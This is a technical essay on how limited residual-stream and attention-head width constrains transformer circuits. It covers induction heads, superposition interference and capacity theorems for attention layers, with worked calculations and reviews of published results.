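# Bandwidth limits in transformer circuits: what idealized accounts of induction, copying and retrieval leave out

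## What a circuit explanation says and where network width enters it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain these predictions by the computations inside the network, usually in terms of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph. The nodes are components, or features that the components represent, and the edges represent information flowing from one node to another.

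In a transformer, all messages at a given token share one vector of fixed length, and the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, work with far fewer numbers. This limited capacity is usually called bandwidth. Circuit diagrams don't show it, because they draw each edge as its own line, as if every sender and receiver had a separate connection. Determining whether bandwidth matters for the accuracy of circuit explanations requires knowing what those explanations assume.

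### The residual stream and the attention head

Most of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the network keeps one vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model stores for that token. Every later layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. The stream itself does no processing, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. The number of entries in the vector is the residual width, d_model. The models studied in the paper typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer and a residual width of 12 × 64 = 768. Large models can have widths in the tens of thousands.

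Two kinds of layer use the stream. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at one position at a time. Attention layers consist of several heads that run in parallel, and only they move information between positions. For a head at position i, with x_i the stream at that position, the computation is:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_head

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m)), summing over all positions m up to i

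output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each reduce a stream vector from d_model numbers to d_head numbers, giving a query, a key and a value. The head scores the query at position i against the keys at earlier positions, and the softmax function (the middle line) turns the scores into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a high weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, and W_O expands the result back to d_model numbers.

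Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these formulas separate two jobs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, known as the QK circuit, determines which position the head attends to, and W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it passes through only 64 dimensions. The stream at a source position can therefore change along at least 704 of its 768 independent directions without changing what the head copies.

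Virtual weights follow from the same linear structure. Since components read by multiplication and write by addition, multiplying the output matrix of an early component by the input matrix of a later one gives the early component's direct linear effect on the later one, however many layers lie between them. A virtual weight describes one path at a time and leaves out whatever else is in the stream when the later component reads from it.

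### The standard induction circuit on one sentence

The best-known transformer circuit repeats patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the circuit continues with "sat". Counting each word and the full stop as one token, the first "cat" is at position 2, "sat" at position 3 and the second "cat" at position 9. We write e(cat) for the embedding of "cat".

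1. The embedding matrix writes e(cat) at position 2, e(sat) at position 3 and e(cat) again at position 9. At this point nothing at position 9 has any connection with "sat".
2. A previous-token head, in an early layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At position 3 it reads e(cat) from position 2, multiplies it by its OV matrix P, and writes P e(cat). The stream at position 3 now holds e(sat) + P e(cat), which amounts to "sat, preceded by cat". The key matrix of a later head reads this label.
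3. That later head is the induction head. At position 9 it forms a query from e(cat) and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. With C for its QK matrix, the label at position 3 contributes e(cat)ᵀ C P e(cat) to the score. If C P is a good matching matrix, this number is large when the two words are the same and small otherwise, so most of the attention goes to position 3.
4. The induction head's OV matrix, R, reads e(sat) at position 3 and writes R e(sat) at position 9. The unembedding, the final matrix that gives each vocabulary item its score, reads this vector and raises the score of "sat".

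The matrix P cannot copy e(cat) unchanged, because later heads could not then distinguish "the previous word is cat" from "this word is cat". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the label as a remapped embedding, which points in a new direction nearly at right angles to the old one. The circuit also needs two layers. In that paper's experiments, transformers were trained on text with a 65-character vocabulary and repeated patterns that differed from one sequence to the next. When the characters that set off a pattern were fixed, a two-layer transformer predicted the repeated tokens with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

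In a small enough network, this mechanism is visible directly in the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on 32 tokens and 32 positions, and multiplied out its matrices. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the token that the first had retrieved, and the output layer read what the second had copied. The weights contained little else apart from some noise from random initialization and training.

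The standard account, however, keeps only one term of the score at position 3. The stream at position 9 also has a label, because the word before the second "cat" is "The". Multiplying out the query and the key gives four terms:

(e(cat) + P e(The))ᵀ C (e(sat) + P e(cat)) = e(cat)ᵀ C e(sat) + e(cat)ᵀ C P e(cat) + (P e(The))ᵀ C e(sat) + (P e(The))ᵀ C P e(cat)

Only the second term does the matching. For the head to pick out "sat" reliably, the other three must be close to zero or about equal at every position, which the architecture does not guarantee. In a deeper model, twenty components might have written at each of the two positions, and the same expansion would then have 400 terms.

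### The lossless assumption

Most expositions omit these extra terms by assuming that messages arrive intact. To state this assumption exactly, suppose that component c takes a vector m_c from its source and writes W_c m_c, so that the stream holds x = W_1 m_1 + … + W_n m_n. Communication is lossless if every component c has a fixed reading matrix R_c such that R_c x = m_c, whatever the other messages are. This requires each W_c to preserve its whole message and the messages to occupy linearly independent subspaces of the stream, so their dimensions cannot sum to more than d_model.

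Theoretical work often makes this assumption explicitly. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, assume that the embeddings are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other) and that each head writes into a subspace orthogonal to those of all other heads. A later head can then exactly undo an earlier head's write by applying an inverse. Other papers use a "disentangled" transformer, which concatenates each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. Muşat and colleagues did so in the theoretical part of their 2025 paper and noted that this is "equivalent to a very large residual stream dimension", in which all activations become almost orthogonal.

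In the two-layer model, the stream grows from 2D to 4D to 8D, where D is the size of one item. If each of a layer's H heads appends a full copy of the stream, the layer multiplies the width by 1 + H. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, would end with a stream 13¹² (about 23 trillion) times its starting width. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) notes that the dimension grows with depth in a disentangled transformer but stays constant in a standard one.

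*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a formal equivalence between the two architectures that depends on width. A standard attention-only transformer can reproduce any disentangled one with the same depth and number of heads, provided that its hidden dimension equals the disentangled model's final, enlarged width. Citations can easily omit this condition. For example, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) introduces the disentangled stream as one that "preserves computations from all previous layers" and states the equivalence in a single sentence that does not mention width.

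The idealization is reasonable for the questions these papers address. It let Muşat and colleagues prove that training on their task moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and find that three of the 19 make up the induction head. Such results explain how a circuit forms when the stream has ample room, but they are not evidence that 768 dimensions are enough to provide it.

In an ordinary transformer the assumption enters the induction circuit at four places.

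The previous-token head's output is one of them. The label P e(cat) lies in a space of at most 64 dimensions, while the embedding it comes from has 768. The labels for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens must all fit into those 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call the value vector a "bottleneck activation" because it is the only route from one position to another, unless another head has the same attention pattern, which they note sometimes happens.

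Width also limits the induction head's comparison of tokens. A perfect matching table for 50,000 tokens would have a one wherever a token is compared with itself and a zero everywhere else, so its rank would be 50,000. The product C P has rank at most 64. Matching can still work, because softmax only requires the correct position to score clearly higher than its competitors. There are proofs about capacity, meaning how many tokens a head of a given size can tell apart.

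The width of the residual stream matters whenever several components write at the same position, because they share it. In the small network of Muşat and colleagues, the circuit uses four subspaces: one for the original embeddings, one each for what the two heads retrieve, and one for what the second head retrieves of the first head's output. Each has 32 + 32 = 64 dimensions, so keeping them completely separate takes 256. With 50,000 tokens, the subspace for the original embeddings alone would need 65 times the width of a 768-dimensional stream.

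Softmax attention, the remaining place, works differently. It gives every available position a weight above zero, so no head attends only to one token. Suppose the correct position's score exceeds every other score by the same margin in a context of 2,048 tokens, the size in the models of Elhage and colleagues. A margin of 5 gives that position only about 7% of the weight, and reaching 99% takes a margin of about 12.2. Even the previous-token head in their two-layer model gave some weight to the present token and the token two back, so the label on "sat" would contain traces of "sat" and "The" along with "cat". Trained networks seem to use some of their parameters to reduce this problem. In circuits for two-hop induction, which chains two look-ups, Musat and colleagues found "aiding" directions beyond the minimal set that slightly raised accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

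A head that spreads its attention over several tokens would average their contributions even if it had unlimited width. Width does affect how much harm the averaging does, because a later component can separate the contributions if their directions are orthogonal, but only approximately if they overlap.

### Superposition and its noise

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for some property, such as "the previous word is cat". A network can store more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which researchers call superposition. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features add unwanted signal to one another, called interference.

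A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Take k features with random directions f_1 to f_k, each of length one and all active at once, so that the stream holds their sum x. A component reads the first feature by taking the dot product:

f_1 · x = 1 + (f_1 · f_2 + … + f_1 · f_k)

The 1 is the signal and the bracket is noise. The overlap between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. Bietti and colleagues base their model of weight matrices as memories on this fact. For d = 768, a single overlap is only about 0.036, but the squares of independent errors add, so k overlaps together give noise of about √(k/d). With 50 active features in 768 dimensions, the noise is √(50/768), or about 0.26, against a signal of 1.

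Whether noise of 0.26 is a lot depends on the task. If a component treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that a feature is present, it will wrongly detect an absent feature about 2.5% of the time. That may be tolerable for a single yes-or-no question, but with 50,000 possible labels it means about 1,250 false positives at one position. A head has fewer dimensions, and 50 random features in 64 dimensions would give noise of about 0.88. That figure is too pessimistic, because training can shape the head's matrices to keep most of the 50 features out.

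Fifty fixed features would fit in 768 dimensions with no overlap. The noise arises because any 50 features from a much larger set may be active on a given text, and no arrangement can keep every possible combination orthogonal.

The estimate is a baseline for random directions, and real networks can depart from it either way. Training may give well-separated directions to features that often occur together. It may also give similar directions to features with related meanings, which makes confusion between them more likely. Bietti and colleagues observed that learned weight matrices often pick out one embedding from a sum and filter out the rest. There is also some doubt about how far superposition describes large language models, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but they cite work showing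 that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

### A warning in the original account

Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the framework, expected residual stream bandwidth "to be in very high demand". An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, their example, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension will read from it. In a stream with 768 dimensions, that is 76,800 neurons writing and another 76,800 reading. They also reported hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information that other layers have written, which they linked to the demand for bandwidth.

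The same paper gives two reasons for optimism about space in the stream. Token embeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other uses. Each head also uses only a small part of the stream, so two heads can easily write to separate parts. However, there is not enough room for every head in the model to do this. If each of the 12 heads in one layer wrote to 64 dimensions of its own, that layer would fill the entire width of 768, and heads in later layers would have to share those dimensions.

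Elhage and colleagues also gave the bottleneck as a major reason for working with virtual weights instead of studying the stream directly. This was sensible, but an analysis that follows one path at a time leaves out the other signals in the stream, so its results do not show the crowding that motivated the method.

Later accounts of the circuit left out the warning. Less than three months afterwards, Olsson and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, described a mechanism in which one head copies information from the previous token into each token, and another uses that information to find the right place and copy what follows. They cautioned that real induction heads show the defining behaviour imperfectly, but in describing the mechanism they said nothing about how much information a head can carry. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the residual stream a "shared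 communication channel" and, in a case study of the induction circuit, describe the previous-token head as writing "every token's information to the next position". They discuss superposition as a question about what features and neurons represent, but not in their account of how the two heads communicate. These omissions are understandable in a textbook example, but they mean that a newcomer could learn the standard account without learning that it depends on network width.

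### Three claims that need different evidence

The argument that the standard account is wrong because the channel is narrow involves at least three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The weakest claim, which has good support, is that the standard account is incomplete because the model's behaviour depends on more than the two heads and the messages in the diagram. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that a simple version of the account explained 35% of the loss in a small model and a somewhat more general version 89%, because information also flowed along other paths. After correcting a software bug, Elhage and colleagues found that two induction heads in their own two-layer model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. However, the existence of extra paths is not evidence that any path is lossy. A network of unlimited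 width might use the same additional heads simply because longer matches predict the next word better.

A stronger claim is that information is lost, meaning that the component that uses it cannot recover something another component wrote or had available to write. In the example, this would mean that the label on "sat" no longer distinguishes "cat" from "dog" once the induction head has formed its key. Showing this requires a measurement at the receiving component. It also matters whether the loss affects the prediction, because the task may require a head to discard details such as a word's font or its distance from the last comma.

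The strongest claim is that limited bandwidth causes the information loss. Information can also be lost because attention is spread over too many tokens, because training stopped before the head learned to match well, or because the training data never rewarded keeping it. To establish the cause, one would have to vary the number of dimensions while holding the rest of the network fixed, and show that information loss shrinks as dimensions are added and grows as they are removed. This is difficult because a wider residual stream or a larger head also has more parameters, which may improve the model for reasons unrelated to bandwidth.

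## What can be proved about how much an attention layer can match

At most 64 vectors in 64 dimensions can be mutually orthogonal, but an attention head of that width can still distinguish 50,000 tokens. Being able to distinguish them doesn't guarantee that the head can concentrate its attention on the right one, and a small calculation shows how large the gap between these two abilities can be.

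### Identifying a token with 64 numbers

Suppose each of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary items has a random code of 64 entries, each +1 or −1, and a head uses the code as both query and key. A token compared with itself scores 64. Two different tokens score the sum of 64 random signs, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of √64 = 8. For any one token, the highest of the 50,256 wrong scores is about 33 on average, and the usual upper bound on that average, 8√(2 ln 50,257), is about 37. Even the two most similar codes in the vocabulary would typically score only 46 or 48 against each other, so every token would score highest against itself.

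The match can have the highest score and still get little of the attention. The head divides its scores by √64 = 8 before applying softmax, which leaves the match with a score of 8 and the mismatches with scores that have a standard deviation of 1. After exponentiation, the match contributes e⁸, or about 2,981, and each mismatch contributes about 1.65 on average. With 1,000 mismatches, the match gets 2,981 / (2,981 + 1,650), or about 64% of the attention. With 100,000, it gets about 2%, and nearly everything the head copies comes from the wrong positions.

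Larger weights can fix much of this. Doubling the query matrix raises the match's contribution to e¹⁶, about 8.9 million, and that of an average mismatch to only about 7.4. The match then gets about 92% of the attention against 100,000 distractors. In this example, a fixed width is enough to identify the match with almost no loss, but the share of attention it receives depends on the context length and the size of the weights.

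The same dilution occurs without any interference, entirely because of the scale of the scores. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, treat all embeddings as exactly orthogonal. In their construction of the standard induction circuit, the previous-token head gives the right position a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0. Its attention weight on the right position t tokens into the text is therefore e/(t + e − 1), which is 2.7% at t = 100.

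Attention stays sharp only if the scale of its scores grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on tables of cards. A softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores) tuned for 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, and one tuned for 32 failed from 256. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew gave correct results at every size tried, up to 364 cards. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, calls this problem "attention fading" and discusses multiplying the scores by s log n as a remedy, where n is the context length and each head learns its own s.

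Ordinary language models have no such multiplier unless their designers add one, and sharp attention is harder to train. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) measured how sensitive the attention weights in GPT-2 small's 144 heads are to small changes in the scores. At low temperatures T, this sensitivity rose in proportion to 1/T. At temperatures of 1 and above, it was two orders of magnitude lower, but the heads were also less selective.

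### Storing arbitrary relations

Matching a token with itself follows one simple rule, but a head may instead need to match each token with some other token, such as a country with its capital. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asked how many such pairings one attention layer can store. In the paper's task, a directed graph links each of m items to the items it should attend to. The layer receives a context containing some of the items and has to find each one's neighbours within it, using the same weights for every possible context. The limited resource is the total key width D_K, which is the number of heads times the dimensions per head. For one layer of GPT-2 small, D_K is 12 × 64 = 768.

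Adler's main model leaves out softmax and the OV circuit. Each head scores a pair of items in the usual way, and the layer classifies the pair as linked if the highest score from any head exceeds a fixed threshold.

A counting argument gives the minimum width. The query and key matrices together hold 2 · d_model · D_K numbers. If each number carries b usable bits, the layer can take at most about 2^(2b · d_model · D_K) distinguishable settings. Every graph the layer might have to store needs a setting of its own, and there are C(m(m − 1), m′) graphs with m′ links. Taking logarithms gives

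D_K ≥ constant × (m′ / d_model) × log(m² / m′)

When each item has exactly one target and each target one source, m′ equals m and the requirement becomes m log m / d_model. Adler proved the same bound for real-valued weights, provided that a fixed margin separates links from non-links and that the weights and embeddings have bounded size. Both versions also hold for softmax attention.

Adler generalized the random codes of the example above to show that this width is nearly enough. Each item's key is a random code of plus and minus ones, and its query is the code of its target. If the embeddings are one-hot (each item has a dimension to itself), the query and key matrices can store these codes as tables. One head with a number of dimensions proportional to log m then recovers every link.

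Real embeddings are compressed, with far more items than dimensions, so the head cannot look up an item's code directly. Adler's construction first multiplies the embedding by the transpose of the whole embedding table. This gives approximately a one-hot vector, with a large entry for the item itself and small unwanted entries for all the others, because their embeddings overlap slightly. Each unwanted entry brings in a little of the wrong code. If a head is responsible for B targets, the dominant noise in its scores is about

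(B / d_model) × √(d_k log m)

where d_k is the width of the head. The signal is proportional to d_k, so the head needs a width of at least about (B / d_model)² log m.

Because this expression squares m / d_model, several small heads need less total width than one large head. A single head that serves all m items needs a width of about (m / d_model)² log m. If m / d_model heads each serve d_model items, each needs only about log m dimensions, for a total of (m / d_model) log m. That matches the counting bound up to a constant. With 50,257 items and 768 dimensions, the single head would need about 65 times as much key width as the small heads combined. Each query here has only one target, so the benefit doesn't come from attending to several places at once. But the heads must compete. If the layer simply added up their raw scores, they would be equivalent to one wide head and would collect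 the same noise. Adler's single-head figure applies to this way of building the matrices, and another single-head design might do better.

Softmax increases the number of dimensions needed. In the worked example, the match has a scaled score of √d_k, which must exceed the logarithm of the number of distractors for the match to receive more than half the attention. Without larger weights, this takes 144 dimensions for 100,000 distractors, although 64 were enough to identify the token. Adler's softmax construction therefore uses heads whose width is proportional to (log m)², which raises the total to (m / d_model)(log m)². The context must also be long compared with the number of heads, because heads that are not responsible for an item spread their attention almost evenly, and in a short context these contributions could push a wrong item over the threshold. Whether the extra logarithm is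 necessary remains open.

### How well trained layers follow the formula

Adler trained the simplified layer on random one-to-one relations among 64 to 512 items, using fixed random embeddings of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. For each combination, Adler looked for the smallest key width at which some number of heads found the links almost perfectly (an F1 score of at least 0.99). Accuracy rose steeply within a narrow range of widths. The thresholds fitted D_K = 1.19 × m log m / d_model with an R² of 0.944. Excluding three points at 16 dimensions, where the theory's conditions fail, gave a slope of 0.966 and an R² of 0.992. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m / d_model, and each head had only 5 to 24 dimensions.

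In a second set of runs, Adler gave each of 128 items up to 16 targets. The required width increased with the number of links but hardly depended on the number of items itself.

Adler ran a more realistic test on a complete transformer block with softmax, values and a small MLP. The test used 6,144 common tokens with fixed 768-dimensional GPT-2 embeddings, and paired each token with another through a random relation that the block had to learn. Each context had 16 slots, and each slot held the sum of two token embeddings. Given a query token, the block had to recall its partner, find the slot containing that partner, and output the other token in the slot, so each query needed information from only one slot.

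Blocks with two or more heads became steadily more accurate as the key width rose from 64 to 512, and the best were close to perfect at about 512. Splitting the width among too many heads could lower accuracy, as it did with eight heads of 8 dimensions. In single-head blocks with a key width of 256 or more, however, some training runs collapsed to an accuracy near zero, while the others stayed at about 0.81 even as the width increased.

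The stall is compatible with the theory, since (m / d_model)² log m is about 560 for this setting, slightly more than the largest width tested. The collapse looks more like a failure of training. A head with 512 dimensions can represent anything that a head with 128 can, so lack of capacity cannot explain why some wider heads did worse.

### Applying the formula to GPT-2 small

For one arbitrary one-to-one relation over GPT-2's entire vocabulary, m log m / d_model with natural logarithms gives about 710 dimensions. Taken literally, this single relation would use nearly all of the 768 dimensions in a layer of GPT-2 small.

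That extrapolation can be checked against the 6,144-item run, for which the same formula gives only about 70 dimensions. Accuracy levelled off near 512, about seven times as many. The softmax version comes much closer if its unknown constant is set to 1.

| Estimate of the key width needed | 6,144 items | 50,257 items |
|---|---|---|
| m ln m / d_model | 70 | 710 |
| The same with the fitted slope of 1.19 | 83 | 840 |
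| Fit to the runs with several targets per item | 46 | 470 |
| Softmax version, m (ln m)² / d_model | 610 | 7,700 |
| Width at which trained blocks levelled off | about 512 | no run |

The estimates for the full vocabulary range from 470 to 7,700, and one successful prediction with a freely chosen constant is weak support for the highest. Besides softmax, the full block differed from the simplified layer in having real embeddings, two tokens in each slot, a second retrieval step and a fixed limit on training time. The results support the claim that required width grows with the number of stored links and shrinks with the width of the stream, but they do not determine the capacity of a GPT-2 layer to within a factor of ten.

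The counting bound alone is much looser. Specifying one of the 50,257! possible one-to-one relations takes about 712,000 bits, and the query and key matrices of one GPT-2 small layer contain about 1.18 million numbers. At 16 usable bits per number, the bound requires only 29 key dimensions. Nobody has shown that attention can use its weights that efficiently, so the true requirement may be much higher.

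GPT-2's layout is also far from the best one for Adler's construction, which would have about 65 heads of roughly 11 dimensions each. With 12 heads, each would have to handle about 4,200 targets, and the total width required under the noise formula would rise about 5.5-fold.

### Why matching identical tokens is cheap

The counting bound applies to a layer design that must be able to store any relation, because each possible relation requires a different setting of the weights. An induction head uses only the relation of a token to itself, which is known in advance and so takes no bits to specify. None of the figures above therefore measures the resources that induction requires.

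The head can also skip the noisy step of converting embeddings back to one-hot vectors. Suppose the embeddings are random unit vectors in 768 dimensions and the head applies the same random 64-dimensional projection to queries and keys. The projection roughly preserves dot products, so a token still scores about 1 against itself. Different tokens score about 0, with a typical error of 0.13, almost the same as the 8/64 in the worked example. Unlike an arbitrary table of countries and capitals, matching a token to itself needs only a single linear rule for the whole vocabulary, and the width required grows only with log m.

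Other results also show that this kind of matching needs little width. Likhosherstov (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved that a fixed head can approximate any sparse attention pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others, with a width that grows logarithmically with sequence length. The proof uses input vectors chosen to suit the pattern, which a trained model can produce only as far as its earlier layers allow. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) constructs a single softmax head that finds the only position whose key is identical to the query and retrieves its value exactly, using a precision of order log n bits.

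In the standard induction circuit, the label has already passed through the previous-token head's 64 dimensions. The induction head need not lose more information if it reads those same 64 directions. A greater difficulty is that real embeddings are not random. "Cat" and "cats" probably have similar vectors, and a projection that separates random tokens well may leave such pairs close together. Adler also expects realistic embeddings to interfere more than random ones. The proofs therefore show that 64 dimensions can be enough for the match, but whether a particular trained head achieves it has to be measured.

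### What a second layer contributes

Other theorems concern induction itself, and people sometimes cite them as evidence of limited capacity. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that if a one-layer transformer solves the task on sequences of length n, the product of its number of heads, its dimension and its bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, constant dimension and precision of order log n.

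The proof treats the transformer's task as a communication problem between two people, Alice and Bob. Take the sequence e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, where each f is an arbitrary bit, one of the e's is a question mark and the rest are zeros. The correct final output is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows only where the question mark is. A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by a sum of weights, and each sum splits into a part that depends on Alice's bits and a part that depends on Bob's question mark. Alice can send Bob her part for every head in a message of length proportional to h · d · p bits, and Bob can then compute the transformer's answer. But Bob might need any one of the k bits, and Alice does not know which, so her message must contain at least k bits. Since n = 2k + 1, the product h · d · p must grow with n.

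In this proof, a single layer's key at each f depends only on that bit and its position, not on the question mark before it, so the head cannot favor that position. Without a previous-token head to supply the missing information, a single layer can succeed only by summarizing the whole sequence in its output. The alphabet has only three symbols, so the obstacle cannot be fitting a large vocabulary into a narrow head.

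The theorem's bound is also too loose to constrain a real model. A layer with 12 heads, 64 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers can pass on 12,288 bits. A context of 1,024 tokens contains only about 500 of Alice's bits, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution at that length, though it does not show that one exists either.

Sanford and colleagues' bound depends on limited precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) gave the first lower bound on the size of one-layer softmax transformers that holds even with unlimited precision. The bound applies to the task of composing two functions. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, showed that a single attention-only layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits (whether the number of ones is odd) but not of k + 1 bits, even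 with unlimited embedding width and precision.

Their argument starts from the fact that the layer's decision depends on the sign of a sum of k fractions, one for each head. Multiplying out the denominators gives a sum of terms with k factors each. Each factor depends on at most one input bit, so every term ignores at least one of the k + 1 bits. Flipping an ignored bit changes the parity but not the term, so every term cancels when the expanded sum is added up over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd. The total is therefore zero, but a correct layer would give a nonzero total.

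The same argument shows that k heads in one layer cannot perform induction with k + 1 chained look-ups. This circuit fails even with unlimited bandwidth, so failure on a retrieval task is not in itself evidence of limited bandwidth.

One attempt to get around the one-layer obstacle is consistent with this reading. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) changed attention so that each key also reflects how it differs from preceding keys. A small one-layer model with this change to the keys alone reached 0.949 accuracy on induction, while the same change to the queries alone left it below chance. The modified layer doesn't meet the assumptions of Sanford and colleagues' theorem, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. The change gave no benefit on another version of the induction task.

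### The rank of a single head

Theorems about rank apply more directly to the width of one head. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun et al., 2020) proves that a head can produce every pattern of positive attention weights over n linearly independent token vectors if its width is at least n. A narrower head fails for at least one combination of inputs and pattern. By this standard, almost every language model has a bottleneck, because contexts are much longer than the usual head width of 64 or 128.

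The standard is far stricter than most tasks require. The proof of the negative half uses one small example with two tokens and one dimension. The second token's vector is zero, so all its scores are zero and it must attend equally to both tokens. This shows that some patterns are impossible, but not that processing language requires them. The sparse patterns in Likhosherstov's theorem, which include attending to one matching token, need only logarithmic width.

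Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared versions of BERT-large, a language model with a stream of 1,024 dimensions, that divided the same parameters among 8, 16 or 32 heads of 128, 64 or 32 dimensions each. Scores on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD fell from 90.89 to 90.61 to 90.45 as the number of heads rose. The loss is small for heads a quarter as wide, and it may come from the narrower heads, the larger number of them, or both.

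*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) gives a stronger separation. The task is to return whichever of several vectors is closest to a query vector, with all vectors drawn at random from a sphere in d dimensions. One full-width head can do this to any accuracy, for any number of candidates, by using the identity as its QK matrix. The number of rank-r heads needed for a relative error of ε grows roughly as (d/r)^(1/ε), and for very high accuracy it grows exponentially with d − r.

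These bounds hold with only two candidates, even when each head can compute its attention weights by any function of the query and an r-dimensional projection of the candidates, so neither long contexts nor softmax can explain the failure. Of the theorems here, this is the clearest case of narrow heads causing a loss.

This result is compatible with the worked example, in which 64 dimensions were plenty, because the correct answer stood out much more there. A query that matches a stored token exactly has a dot product of 1 with it and almost 0 with the others, and a projection adds an error of only 0.13. A random query in 768 dimensions has a dot product of about 0.04 with each of two random candidates, and the head must compare these two small numbers. If it uses only 64 random directions out of 768, it will choose the larger one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

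Exact induction resembles the first case. Retrieval by meaning, where the task is to pick the best of several passages loosely related to the query, is closer to the second. However, the random vectors in the theorem have no structure for a narrow head to exploit. If the relevant differences between real tokens lie in a few directions, a head can learn to read those directions.

Additional layers help somewhat. Amsel and colleagues constructed a two-layer network in which many rank-one heads each choose between two candidates with accuracy barely above chance, and the second layer takes a majority vote. The number of heads grows as d³/ε² instead of exponentially. The construction needs extra dimensions to count the votes, and they give it only for two candidates. They conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size works for every number of candidates.

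They also trained standard transformers with a 64-dimensional stream on a version of the task in which the network had to return the farthest of 16 vectors. One-layer networks succeeded with full-width heads but failed with 32-dimensional heads, even when they had 128 of them. Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Narrow heads may also lose accuracy unevenly. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) trained heads of limited width to imitate an attention pattern that depended only on the angle between vectors in three dimensions, and so treated all directions alike. For sharply peaked attention at a width of 8, the trained heads had an error of about 0.21, against 0.26 for the best head of a type that also treats all directions alike. The trained heads reached the lower error by being more accurate in some directions than in others. If language models do the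 same, a head could match some tokens reliably and confuse others, and its average accuracy would not show the difference.

### Wide heads in long contexts

Adler's results favour many narrow heads for storing arbitrary pairs in the weights, while those of Amsel and colleagues favour wide heads for comparing vectors supplied in the context. Both can be right because the tasks differ. Long-context retrieval in a language model is mostly a matter of comparing vectors in the context. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) tested how head width affects this retrieval by training models from scratch with the same attention budget divided into heads of 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. They varied only the layers that attend to the full context, a quarter of the total.

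After long-context training, the models with 3 billion parameters scored 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9, in order of increasing head width, on 13 tasks from the RULER benchmark, which mostly require finding items in texts of 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. Training loss hardly changed with head width, so a researcher looking only at loss would have concluded that width was unimportant. After a further round of fine-tuning, the models averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 on short tasks without retrieval.

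The random-code example predicts a benefit of this kind. With 262,144 distractors and unscaled weights, a match would receive about 16% of the attention in a head of 128 dimensions and over 99.9% in a head of 512. But in Tokui and colleagues' smaller models, which have 0.6 billion parameters, differences in attention sharpness did not fully account for the gap. When they repeated the long-context training with all the query, key, value and output matrices frozen, scores rose by 0, 4.0 and 7.4 points for the three widths. Training those matrices too added about two points in each case. Most of the advantage therefore came from changes elsewhere in the network, such as in the embeddings and MLPs, and wider heads somehow made those changes more useful.

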